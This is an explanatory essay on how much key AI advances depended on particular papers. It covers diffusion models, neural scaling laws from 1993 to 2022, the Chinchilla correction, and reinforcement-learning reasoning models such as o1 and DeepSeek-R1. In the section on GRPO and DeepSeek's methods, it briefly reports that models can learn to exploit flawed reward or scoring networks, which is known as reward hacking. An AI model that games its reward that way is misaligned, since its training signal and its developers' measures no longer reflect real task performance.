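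Without Ho and colleagues, progress would probably have been delayed by six months to a year. Song and Ermon posted an improved version of their own method three days before Ho's paper, and a revision that autumn reported an FID of 10.87. Sohl-Dickstein had already told Song about the connection between diffusion and score-based models, and the two soon began working together. Their joint paper came five months after Ho's, but it borrowed from his network, so without him it would have taken longer to reach the same quality.

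The continuous-time equation changed how researchers thought about the subject more than it improved image quality. Another Stanford paper had described a sampler that worked without adding random noise at each step a month earlier, so researchers would have found the smooth paths within months anyway. Removing any one of the three flow papers would have delayed the method by weeks, and removing all three might have delayed it by a year, during which people would have kept using ordinary diffusion models.

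| What is missing | Delay to the idea | Delay to convincing images |
|---|---|---|
| The 2015 diffusion paper | 4 years | 0 to 1 year |
| Song and Ermon's 2019 paper | little, since diffusion already existed | 1 to 2 years |
| Ho and colleagues' 2020 paper | none | 6 to 12 months |
| The continuous-time paper | a few months to a year | little |
| One of the 2022 flow papers | weeks | none |

For the public, the delays might have been even shorter, because programs can draw a picture from a written description without diffusion. OpenAI's first DALL·E, in January 2021, used a Transformer that produced an image piece by piece, as a language model produces text. In June 2022 Google's Parti, built on the same principle, slightly outscored the company's diffusion model, Imagen, on a standard test. But Parti needed 20 billion weights. Without diffusion, such programs would probably have arrived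 at about the same time but cost more to run, and fewer people could have used them on a home computer.

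## Scaling laws, 1993 to 2022

Before paying to train a network with 20 billion weights, a company would like to know how good the network will be. *Scaling laws* let researchers estimate this from smaller networks. A scaling law is a formula that relates a network's error to the amount of training data, the number of weights or the computing power used in training, and it usually has the form of a *power law*:

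error = a + b/n^α

Here n is the amount of data (or weights, or computing power), a is the error that remains however large n gets, and α sets how fast the rest shrinks. If a is 10 percent, b is 200 percent and α is 0.5, the error is 10 + 200/50 = 14 percent with 2,500 training examples, 12 percent with 10,000 and 11 percent with 40,000. Every fourfold increase in data halves the part of the error above a. With α = 0.095, which OpenAI later measured for language, halving that part takes about 1,500 times as much data. On a graph with logarithmic scales, that part forms a straight line, which researchers can extend from a few cheap experiments to an expensive one.

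### Finding the line

In 1993 a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories had 60,000 handwritten digits but did not have time to train every promising network on all of them, because a single run took three weeks. Comparing the networks on a small sample was risky, since one that led at 10,000 digits might fall behind by 15,000. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues instead fitted a power law to each network's results on small samples to predict its error on the full set. As the training set grows, the error on the training digits rises and the error on new digits falls, at about the same rate, toward a shared limit, a. If a network gets 14 percent of new digits and about 6 percent of its training digits wrong, then a is their average, about 10 percent, and more data could remove the other 4 percentage points of error on new digits.

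The group used three measurements of an enlarged version of LeNet, Yann LeCun's digit-reading network, to predict that it would make less than half as many errors as the original when trained on the full set. They then spent three weeks training it, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, published in December 2017 by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, tested the idea far more widely. They trained networks on pieces of a data set, each roughly twice the size of the last, and searched for the best network for each piece. This took about 50 years of GPU time. The exponent α was about 0.3 for images and speech, 0.13 for translation, and between 0.06 and 0.1 for language models. Theory had predicted 0.5 or 1, and nobody could explain the difference. Better network designs reduced the error at every data size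 but hardly changed α.

Baidu's main formula covered only data. In September 2019 Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, combined data and model size. With N for the number of weights and D for the amount of data, the core of their formula is

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the error from too small a network and the third is the error from too little data, so enlarging only the network or only the dataset soon stops helping. They fitted the formula to ImageNet networks with at most a sixteenth of the full number of weights and an eighth of the images. Its predictions for larger networks were off by 4.5 percent on average.

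In January 2020 *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, extended the lines much further. They worked mainly with Transformers and measured data in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Doubling the number of weights lowered the loss by 5 percent, and ten times as much computing power, used efficiently, lowered it by 11 percent.

| Work | Range tested | Exponents |
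|---|---|---|
| Cortes and colleagues | up to 60,000 digits | 0.5 to 1 for data |
| Hestness and colleagues | two to three powers of ten in data, in four fields | about 0.07 to 0.35 for data |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | up to 1.2 million images or 100 million words, and about 45 million weights | fitted separately for nine data sets |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 22 million to 23 billion tokens, 768 to 1.5 billion weights | 0.095 for data, 0.076 for weights, 0.050 for compute |

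### How many discoveries were there?

Judging by the citations, Baidu's result was a rediscovery. Hestness and colleagues don't cite the Bell Labs paper, though both groups cite a 1992 article by Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby that applied statistical physics to learning. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) does cite the Bell Labs paper, along with papers from 1999 and 2018 on predicting accuracy from smaller samples. Rosenfeld's team cites the 2018 paper.

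Other researchers had power laws in their data without recognizing them. Hestness's team later saw an apparent power law in Michele Banko and Eric Brill's 2001 experiments with a billion words of text. In 2017 Chen Sun and colleagues concluded that accuracy in image recognition grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, a relationship that looks much like a power law over a limited range.

The papers of 2019 and 2020 both cite Baidu's, so neither team discovered the law for data independently. But the two teams may well have extended it to model size independently of each other. Kaplan and colleagues state in a footnote that Rosenfeld's paper appeared after they had finished their own work. If that is literally true, OpenAI had its results by September 2019, four months before publishing them. Dario Amodei, who guided the OpenAI project, had earlier been the first author of a Baidu paper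 on speech recognition that showed power-law gains from more data.

### Betting on the line

Researchers could find the power law with modest computers and some patience, but acting on it meant spending millions of dollars on a single training run, with the loss falling by about a tenth for each tenfold increase in cost. The law did not predict what a lower loss would be worth, and Kaplan and colleagues themselves asked whether it would make models better at useful tasks.

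OpenAI took the risk with GPT-3, a language model it published in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as the largest model in the scaling study. Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, was also an author of the study. Over the next two years, Google, DeepMind, AI21 Labs and a partnership of Microsoft and Nvidia built models of similar size or larger. Some observers who knew the trends instead expected the growth in compute to stop and an AI winter to follow. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, and at that rate a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025.

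Baidu published its scaling law for language models two and a half years before GPT-3, and computing power would not have prevented it from building a similar model first. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Nvidia's V100 card dates from 2017. If each card managed 30 trillion useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would have needed four months.

But Baidu's results gave little reason to try. The exponent for language models was about 0.066, so halving a model's loss would take some 36,000 times as much data. Halving the errors in speech recognition would take only ten times as much, though the comparison is rough because the two measures of error differ. A company with a speech product to improve would sensibly have spent its money on speech recognition. Hestness's team valued language models mainly as components of speech recognition and translation systems. Nobody had yet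 shown that a program trained only to predict the next word could answer questions or summarize a text, as OpenAI's GPT-2 did to some extent in 2019.

Baidu also lacked some of the means. Its language models were recurrent, although the Transformer had come out six months before its paper. Its largest networks ran out of GPU memory, and splitting a network across several GPUs would have required significant software changes. A team that read Baidu's paper, adopted the Transformer at once and found a willing sponsor might have had a model like GPT-3 a year or so early, but it would have had to guess that the model would be useful.

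Publishing OpenAI's scaling paper had little effect on when GPT-3 appeared, because the people who trained the model already knew the results. Losing the whole group would have mattered more, but the largest language models were growing about tenfold a year anyway, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights in February 2019 to 17 billion in Microsoft's Turing-NLG a year later. A fair guess is that without the group, a model like GPT-3 would have arrived one to two years later.

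### The wrong exponent

Training a Transformer with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND operations, so a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They concluded that the best N grows as C^0.73, where C is the compute, and the best D only as C^0.27. With 1,000 times the compute, the model should be about 155 times larger but trained on only 6.5 times as much text.

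In March 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 32 each in this example. Their team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and estimated the exponents in three ways:

| Method | Exponent for N | Exponent for D |
|---|---|---|
| Train each size for several lengths of time and take the best result at each budget | 0.50 | 0.50 |
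| Fix nine budgets and find the best size for each | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fit one formula to all the results | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| OpenAI's result | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The formula in the third method has the same form as the core of Rosenfeld's. With ND fixed, making the model 1 percent larger means giving it 1 percent less text. The first change lowers the loss by 0.01 × αA/N^α, and the second raises it by 0.01 × βB/D^β. At the best split, the two cancel:

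αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Therefore, N^α has to grow in proportion to D^β, and when α and β are about equal, N and D have to grow at about the same rate. Rosenfeld and colleagues had derived the same condition by December 2019, a month before OpenAI published its advice, but they hadn't applied it to large language models.

DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. The table includes both models' scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks.

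| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per weight | 1.1 | 20 |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla did better on almost every test and took much less compute to run. It also used a better version of the training algorithm, so the change in size and data may not account for the whole gain. This was also the only such comparison at full scale.

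### Where the error came from

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the *learning rate*, the size of the training steps. Training programs usually shrink the steps gradually, which improves the loss. In OpenAI's runs, the steps shrank over about 130 billion tokens, and the team also used losses measured partway through. After 10 billion tokens, a model was still being trained with large steps, so it did worse than if the run had been planned to end there. This made short training look less effective than it was.

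In June 2024 two teams published other explanations. Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), first reproduced OpenAI's result and then corrected its method until they got DeepMind's. They traced the difference to three causes:

- OpenAI left the output layer out of its count of weights and compute. In a model with 8 layers and vectors of 512 numbers, this layer has about 26 million weights, as many as the rest of the network combined. With 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, it adds only 5 percent. Small models therefore looked much smaller than they were, so the best size seemed to grow too fast.
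- Training began with a *warm-up*, during which the steps grew from almost nothing over 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, a model with 50 million weights should have finished training after 1 billion. Small models thus seemed to need more text than they really did.
- The settings of the training algorithm did not suit every size of model equally well.

Porian's team also found that shrinking the steps to match the length of each run was not essential to DeepMind's result, so Hoffmann's explanation was at best a minor part of the answer.

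*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about the uncounted weights, largely by calculation. Pearce and Song showed that DeepMind's formula gives exponents close to OpenAI's if one counts weights as OpenAI did and looks only at small models. The two teams published within weeks of each other, but more than two years after Chinchilla. The puzzle took little compute to study, but by then developers had adopted the new rule and had little practical need to know why the old one had failed.

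The new rule has held up better than the details behind it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups have also found that data and model size should grow at roughly equal rates. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), DeepMind's model sizes can be interpreted in three ways that differ by up to 15.2 percent, but the ratio of 20 tokens per weight holds under all three. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that DeepMind's formula fits its own data rather poorly, and that more flexible methods nearly halve the error on held-out points.

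*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the second of DeepMind's methods gives slightly wrong answers even on perfect data. Applied to published results for Meta's Llama 3, it recommends too small a model and wastes the equivalent of 6.5 percent of the training budget, or about $1.4 million, which is much less than OpenAI's rule cost.

### How far can one paper set a field back?

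An influential paper can have a negative counterfactual delay, meaning that progress would have come sooner without it. OpenAI's advice on model size is a likely example. It went uncorrected for 26 months, but it set the field back by less than that, because compute divided badly between model size and training data still produces most of the improvement.

DeepMind's results allow a rough estimate of how much compute was wasted by making models too large. Gopher was about four times too large and was trained on about a quarter of the text it should have been. If both exponents in the formula are 0.34, its removable loss was (4^0.34 + 4^−0.34)/2 = 1.113 times the best possible. Removable loss then falls as C^−0.17, so making up the difference takes 1.113^(1/0.17), or about 1.9, times as much compute. For the Microsoft and Nvidia model, which had 530 billion weights and 270 billion training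 tokens, the factor is about three. Gundlach and colleagues derive a general formula for this multiplier. Training budgets grew 4.1-fold a year, so these factors correspond to between five and nine months of growth. This estimate excludes the extra compute needed to run the oversized models after training.

OpenAI's rule doesn't fully explain this. Applied literally to GPT-3's compute budget, it calls for a model of roughly 300 to 500 billion weights, so OpenAI itself built a much smaller model than the rule recommended. Of the five large models in Hoffmann's list of Chinchilla's predecessors, four were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens, although the largest of the four had three times as many weights as the smallest. This looks more like copying GPT-3 than applying a formula. Without the rule, labs might still have divided their budgets badly. Before 2020 many researchers trained small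 models for far too long, and the paper that proposed the rule argued against that.

The paper itself contained several warnings. It noted that Baidu had found the opposite relation, with data growing faster than model size, though Baidu had asked which network best fits a given data set instead of how to divide a compute budget. It also acknowledged that it had not tested higher learning rates on short runs. At about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute (a petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), its formulas contradicted each other, because one predicted a lower loss than another allowed for the amount of text used. The paper took this as a sign that models might by then have learned nearly everything that text can teach. Gopher used about 6,700 petaflop/s-days, close to the point where the predictions were expected to fail. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the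 paper's advice seems at first sight to conflict with its own exponents, since the loss falls faster with more data than with more weights.

Checking the results would have taken relatively little compute. One run at the largest of the nine budgets in DeepMind's second method used about 1 percent of the compute that trained GPT-3. But few labs had reason to repeat an experiment whose results looked so regular. In Merton's account, rivals stop working on a problem when they hear that someone has solved it, but they are also the people who would have caught a mistake in the solution.

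Without Hoffmann and colleagues, another group would probably have made the correction within 6 to 18 months. Each new model cost more than the last, so developers had more and more reason to check how they divided their budgets, and any large lab could have run the experiments.

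## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, 2024 to 2025

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that got better at mathematics with more reinforcement learning, a second kind of training, and with more writing before it answered. OpenAI kept its method secret. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the announcement, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each published a method that had given them about the same scores as o1.

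Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought*, their working in words and formulas, before they give a final answer. They get better at this through *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial, error and reward. Both Chinese teams knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, so it is hard to judge how long they would have taken without the announcement.

### The recipe

The basic method has four steps:

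1. The model writes several complete solutions to a problem. It picks each token partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, it runs the code on test cases.
3. Training changes the weights so that the successful solutions become more probable and the others less so.
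4. The improved model tries the next problems.

Training rewards correct final answers without grading the steps that lead to them. If solutions that include an arithmetic check reach the right answer more often, training makes such checks more common.

DeepSeek's version is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. It turns each reward rᵢ into an *advantage* by comparing it with the rest of the group:

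Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If a model makes four attempts at 17 × 24 and only the first is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

| Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 | 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 64 | 404 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 10 × 24 = 240, 7 × 24 = 168, added wrongly | 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
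| 17 × 25 = 425, minus 25 | 400 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training then multiplies each solution's advantage by the ratio of the solution's new probability to its old one, and adjusts the model to increase the average of these products. Making the first solution 10 percent more probable raises its product from 1.73 to 1.90. To keep the changes moderate, training caps the gain from changing the ratio and applies a small penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model.

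If three of four answers were right, each right answer would get +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so the rarer result always counts for more. If all four were right or all four wrong, the rewards would not differ and the model would learn nothing from them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that leaves out such groups.

The model therefore has to succeed sometimes before it can improve. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, less than 2 percent of groups of 16 attempts contain a right answer. At a success rate of 15.6 percent, 93 percent of groups do.

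### From STaR to o1

Most of the method was public by March 2022. In *STaR* (2022), a model wrote solutions, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. When it failed, the program gave it the answer and prompted it for reasoning that led there. Apart from this hint, the main difference from GRPO is that STaR ignores wrong solutions instead of making them less probable. In the example above, it would train only on the first attempt. A competent reader could have programmed this in 2022, but the model had to be good enough to start with, and GPT-2 failed even on arithmetic.

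*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward for a group of answers to the same question, which saves memory and computation. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. The gain was useful but gave little indication of the results that followed. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, the team used a trained network to score the solutions. Such a network makes mistakes, and the model can learn to exploit them, which is called *reward hacking*.

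On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on that year's AIME, an American exam for strong high-school mathematicians, while GPT-4o, the company's leading general model, solved 12 percent. Two graphs showed that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. The announcement also included several full chains of thought from o1-preview, the weaker version available to the public that day.

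OpenAI hid the chains of thought in ordinary use, partly for "competitive advantage", and didn't explain how it had rewarded the model during training. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained the model on step-by-step reasoning written by people. DeepSeek soon showed that such examples were unnecessary.

In November 2024, *Tulu 3* (2024) openly described "Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards", in which a program checks the model's answers. This was the last of several training stages, and the resulting models competed with GPT-4o mini rather than o1. The same month, about 11 weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, the public version of o1, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview. It solved 50 percent of the AIME problems in DeepSeek's later tests, compared with the 44.6 percent OpenAI had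 reported for o1-preview.

### Two papers on one day

DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day, as the blogger morluto points out, so neither company could have copied its method from the other's paper. The table gives their scores as percentages of problems solved, except for Codeforces, a programming-contest site, where the score is the percentage of human competitors beaten.

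| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 90.6 | not given |
| o1, December 2024 version | 79.2 | 96.4 | 96.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9 | 95.9 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 77.5 | 96.2 | 94 |

The last four models' mathematics scores differ only slightly. On a 15-problem exam, the gap between Kimi k1.5 and R1 is about a third of a problem.

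DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the more surprising of its two models, by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, without first showing it any worked solutions. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7 percent. In each of the 10,400 training steps, the model generated 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions.

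R1-Zero's solutions got longer, and words such as "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait", which the model used when it went back over its work, was almost absent at first and became frequent after about step 8,000. The team presents this as a sign that the model was discovering new strategies. But at step 8,200 the team also doubled the maximum solution length, and accuracy and length both jumped, so at least part of the sudden improvement came from the team's change.

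R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, the team went back to the base model and trained it on a few thousand readable solutions, most of them cleaned-up versions of R1-Zero's own. They then alternated reinforcement learning with training on about 800,000 examples. R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but its answers to general questions were much better.

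Moonshot also started with examples when it trained Kimi k1.5, which worked with images as well as text. *Kimi k1.5技术报告中文版* (2025), a Chinese translation of its report, lists the stages in order as pretraining, ordinary training on examples, training on long chains of thought, and reinforcement learning. Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* reports that performance kept improving as the token limit during reinforcement learning rose to 128,000. To save computation, the team reused parts of earlier attempts instead of generating every long solution from the beginning.

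Both companies left out two more complicated methods that many researchers had expected to need. DeepSeek tried both and dropped them:

- A *process reward model* scores every step of a solution. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or to tell reliably whether one was correct, and the model could learn to exploit the scoring.
- *Monte Carlo tree search*, which helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, explores many possible continuations before choosing one. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game. DeepSeek also struggled to train a network that could tell which of them were promising.

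OpenAI had not said in its announcement whether o1 used either method, so two companies arrived at much the same simple recipe without being told its details. This is good evidence that a well-equipped team would find the recipe once it looked seriously. Even GRPO was replaceable, since DeepSeek reports that carefully tuned PPO did nearly as well on MATH.

### The accusation of copying

In January 2025 news outlets reported that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Training one model on another's outputs, called *distillation*, can save a great deal of work. In DeepSeek's own experiments, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 47 percent on the AIME when trained by reinforcement learning alone, while a model of the same size trained on R1's outputs reached 72.6 percent.

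If DeepSeek had distilled o1, R1 would be poor evidence that anyone could have found the recipe without OpenAI. *Nature* published a reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper that September, along with the researchers' exchange with the referees. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by AI.

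The revised *DeepSeek-R1* says that the team pretrained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. It also says that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the base model may have gained something from OpenAI indirectly. The data ended in July 2024, two months before o1 came out, so any OpenAI text in it came from earlier models.

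DeepSeek has not released its training data, so outsiders can't check this directly. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be 100 percent sure, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work showed that the recipe was probably good enough without copying. Huan Sun of Ohio State University said the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could offer. Subbarao Kambhampati, who also reviewed the paper, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the company had "basically showed its hand". But in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a researcher in AI governance questioned the paper's claims to innovation and low cost, as well as the review process.

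DeepSeek also repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 was public. After about 10,000 training steps, the model solved 22.3 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's finished version. On the 2025 exam, the figures were 18.1 and 4.6 percent. This shows that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model that was never trained on o1's reasoning, though it doesn't prove what went into R1.

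OpenAI's secrecy also weakens the strongest form of the accusation. o1's full chains of thought would have been the most valuable thing to copy, but apart from a few published examples, users saw only summaries. DeepSeek could still have trained on finished answers, which would have helped less. So there is some doubt about how good R1's starting point would have been without OpenAI, but little doubt that the training method works.

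### What rivals learned from o1

OpenAI announced its success without publishing the method, which gave its rivals a reason to work harder. They learned that reinforcement learning could train models to reason at length, that the gains were large, and that more computing power increased them. Merton, by contrast, expected news of a discovery to make rivals stop.

A hypothetical example shows how the announcement might save time. A laboratory has four ideas for teaching a model to reason: imitating human solutions, scoring each step, searching through a tree, and checking only the final answer. Each takes two months to test, and only checking the final answer works. If the laboratory tests them in random order, it finds the right one after (2 + 4 + 6 + 8)/4 = 5 months on average. If the announcement leads it to drop imitation, the average falls to (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4 months, a saving of only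 one month. The saving is much larger for a laboratory that would otherwise have waited half a year to start or given up after two failures.

DeepSeek's first experiments, on general models with 7 and 16 billion weights, "consistently failed" to produce meaningful improvement on the AIME, and as the solutions got longer, the models mostly repeated themselves. The team saw large gains only with models of 32 billion weights or more. Someone who didn't know about o1 might have concluded from the early failures that the method didn't work. The paper doesn't date those failures, however, so it's unclear whether o1 encouraged the team to continue.

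Other companies were interested in the idea before OpenAI announced o1. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, an introduction to an interview with three of o1's developers, calls the combination of language models with AlphaGo-style learning a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that Anthropic's models had for some months been writing thinking that users didn't see. This interest makes it unlikely that the idea would have gone unexplored for long, though it doesn't show that anyone else was close to o1.

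### How long the delays were, and might have been

Secrecy protected OpenAI's recipe for at most 130 days after the announcement. It probably delayed DeepSeek by less than that, because DeepSeek would have needed some of that time even with OpenAI's instructions. The final training runs took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 for R1, less than 12 days together. DeepSeek released V3, the model built on the same base as R1, only in December 2024. In the autumn, the lack of a strong enough base model may have held DeepSeek back, rather than the lack of OpenAI's recipe.

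DeepSeek puts the computing cost of R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, about 5 percent of the roughly $6 million it spent on the base model. The cost of the reinforcement learning therefore would not have stopped a company that already had a strong base model from trying the method, if it had thought the attempt worthwhile.

If OpenAI had built o1 but said nothing, its rivals would have needed their own reasons to try building a reasoning model. We can't use release dates to put an upper limit on how much longer they would have taken, because every rival reasoning model of late 2024 and early 2025 came out after the announcement. R1 and Kimi k1.5 appeared on the same day, but this doesn't help much with the estimate, since both teams had learned of o1 at the same time.

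The extra delay could have been zero. DeepSeek had GRPO seven months before the September 2024 announcement. The paper's list of contributions credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics, and Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that rewards for final answers alone produce long chains of thought. If they had already seen this result, they learned little from the announcement, but the list gives no dates.

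The paper says that the team experimented on Qwen2-Math-7B "prior to the launch of the first reasoning model". This probably means that Alibaba released the model before o1 came out, rather than that the team ran the experiment before then, since the stated purpose was to use a base model that had not been trained on reasoning like o1's. The results also include the 2025 AIME, so the team did at least some of the testing after R1 came out.

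Without the announcement, rivals might have published up to a year later than they did, with six months as a middle guess. Strong base models were becoming common, and *Tulu 3* had already included answer-checking rewards in an open recipe. Someone would have tried running that stage for longer on a larger model. A year's delay is plausible even though the experiment cost so little, because the gains published in early 2024 were only a few points.

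If OpenAI had never worked on reasoning models, such models would also have arrived later, by at least the time between o1 and its rivals. R1 and Kimi k1.5 came four months after o1. Their teams would probably not have been faster without OpenAI's announcement, so a reasonable estimate is that a model as good as o1 would have arrived at least four months later. For a model as good as o1-preview, the minimum delay is about two months, based on the release of QwQ.

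| What is in question | What the dates establish | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How long secrecy protected the recipe after the announcement | 130 days at most | up to 4 months |
| How much later rivals would have published if OpenAI had stayed silent | no upper limit | 0 to 12 months |
| How much later a model like o1 would have appeared without OpenAI's work | about 4 months at least | 4 to 16 months |

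Without DeepSeek, the recipe would still have been published the same day, in Moonshot's report, but adoption would have been slower, perhaps by a few months. Moonshot's model, Kimi k1.5, had nearly the same scores as R1 but attracted much less attention. People could download R1, study it and train smaller models on its outputs, and by September 2025 they had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face alone. Sun told Scientific American that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way.

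## What counts of simultaneous discoveries show

DeepSeek and Moonshot published nearly the same recipe on the same day in January 2025. Long lists of earlier coincidences like this led Merton to suggest that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge, tools and attention have built up. Other researchers have since counted how many people independently made each discovery, and most recently they have searched millions of citations for simultaneous discoveries that no historian had noticed. Their counts are consistent with a much larger role for luck than Merton's conclusion suggests.

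### Luck and the Poisson distribution

Suppose that many researchers could make a certain discovery in a given period, that each has only a small chance of success, and that nobody's success affects anyone else's. If m is the expected number of people who make it, the probability that exactly k people do is

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!

This is the *Poisson distribution*, which the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested as a model of multiples. If 200 searchers each have a 1 percent chance, for example, m is 2. The table shows the model's predictions for 1,000 possible discoveries when m is 1, next to the 264 multiples that Merton collected.

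| People who make the discovery | Poisson model | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not listed |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.6 | 11 |

In the model, nobody makes 368 of the 1,000 discoveries, or 37 percent. Of the 632 that somebody makes, 264, or 42 percent, are multiples. The match with Merton's total of 264 is a coincidence. So multiples could be very common even if researchers missed more than a third of the discoveries within their reach. For only 5 percent to go unmade, m would have to be 3, and then 84 percent of the discoveries people made would be multiples.

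The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his papers, that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all of the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. In the 1978 paper summarized there, he concluded that total failures must be common and that scientific progress is therefore largely indeterminate. He also thought that lists of multiples probably miss many cases, especially those with only two or three finders. For instance, histories of backpropagation could easily have left out Linnainmaa's Finnish thesis.

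A year later Simonton used data on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare three explanations of multiples: chance, individual genius and the *zeitgeist*, meaning the knowledge and interests that researchers of a period share. Chance explained the data best and the zeitgeist second best, but he ended by combining features of all three. They are easy to combine, since shared knowledge or unusual ability can raise a researcher's chance of success without guaranteeing it.

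The 37 percent is an estimate from the model, however. Merton's list contains no failures or singletons, so the top two rows of the table rest entirely on the model. Suppose there were another 1,000 discoveries, each of which somebody was certain to make, and everybody else dropped the problem on hearing the news. The list of multiples would be the same, but the share of discoveries left unmade would fall to 18 percent. If instead nobody could have made the extra 1,000, the list would still be the same, but the share would rise to 68 percent. Simonton's argument therefore shows that frequent multiples don't prove inevitability, but it doesn't show how much science misses.

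Surveys that start from all the work in a field find far fewer multiples than 42 percent. Clancy reviews several of them. In 1966, 1.2 percent of nearly 2,000 academics said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on, which implies about 2.5 percent over the life of a project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein structure in one database, about 2.9 percent of proteins had independent discoverers. For American patents the figure was at most 0.02 percent. In the Poisson model, a rate of 3 percent means m is about 0.06.

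These surveys mostly cover routine results over short periods, whereas Merton's list consists of discoveries that historians thought worth recording. More people were probably trying to make those discoveries.

### Long tails and displaced papers

The Poisson model fails in the bottom row of the table, where it predicts less than one discovery with six or more finders and Merton's collection has 11. This barely affects the overall fit, because most of his multiples had two or three finders. Li and colleagues found this excess of discoveries with many finders in Merton's collection and three others. These were Simonton's list of 1,434 multiples, a set from the Protein Data Bank (a database of protein structures), and a set they built from citations.

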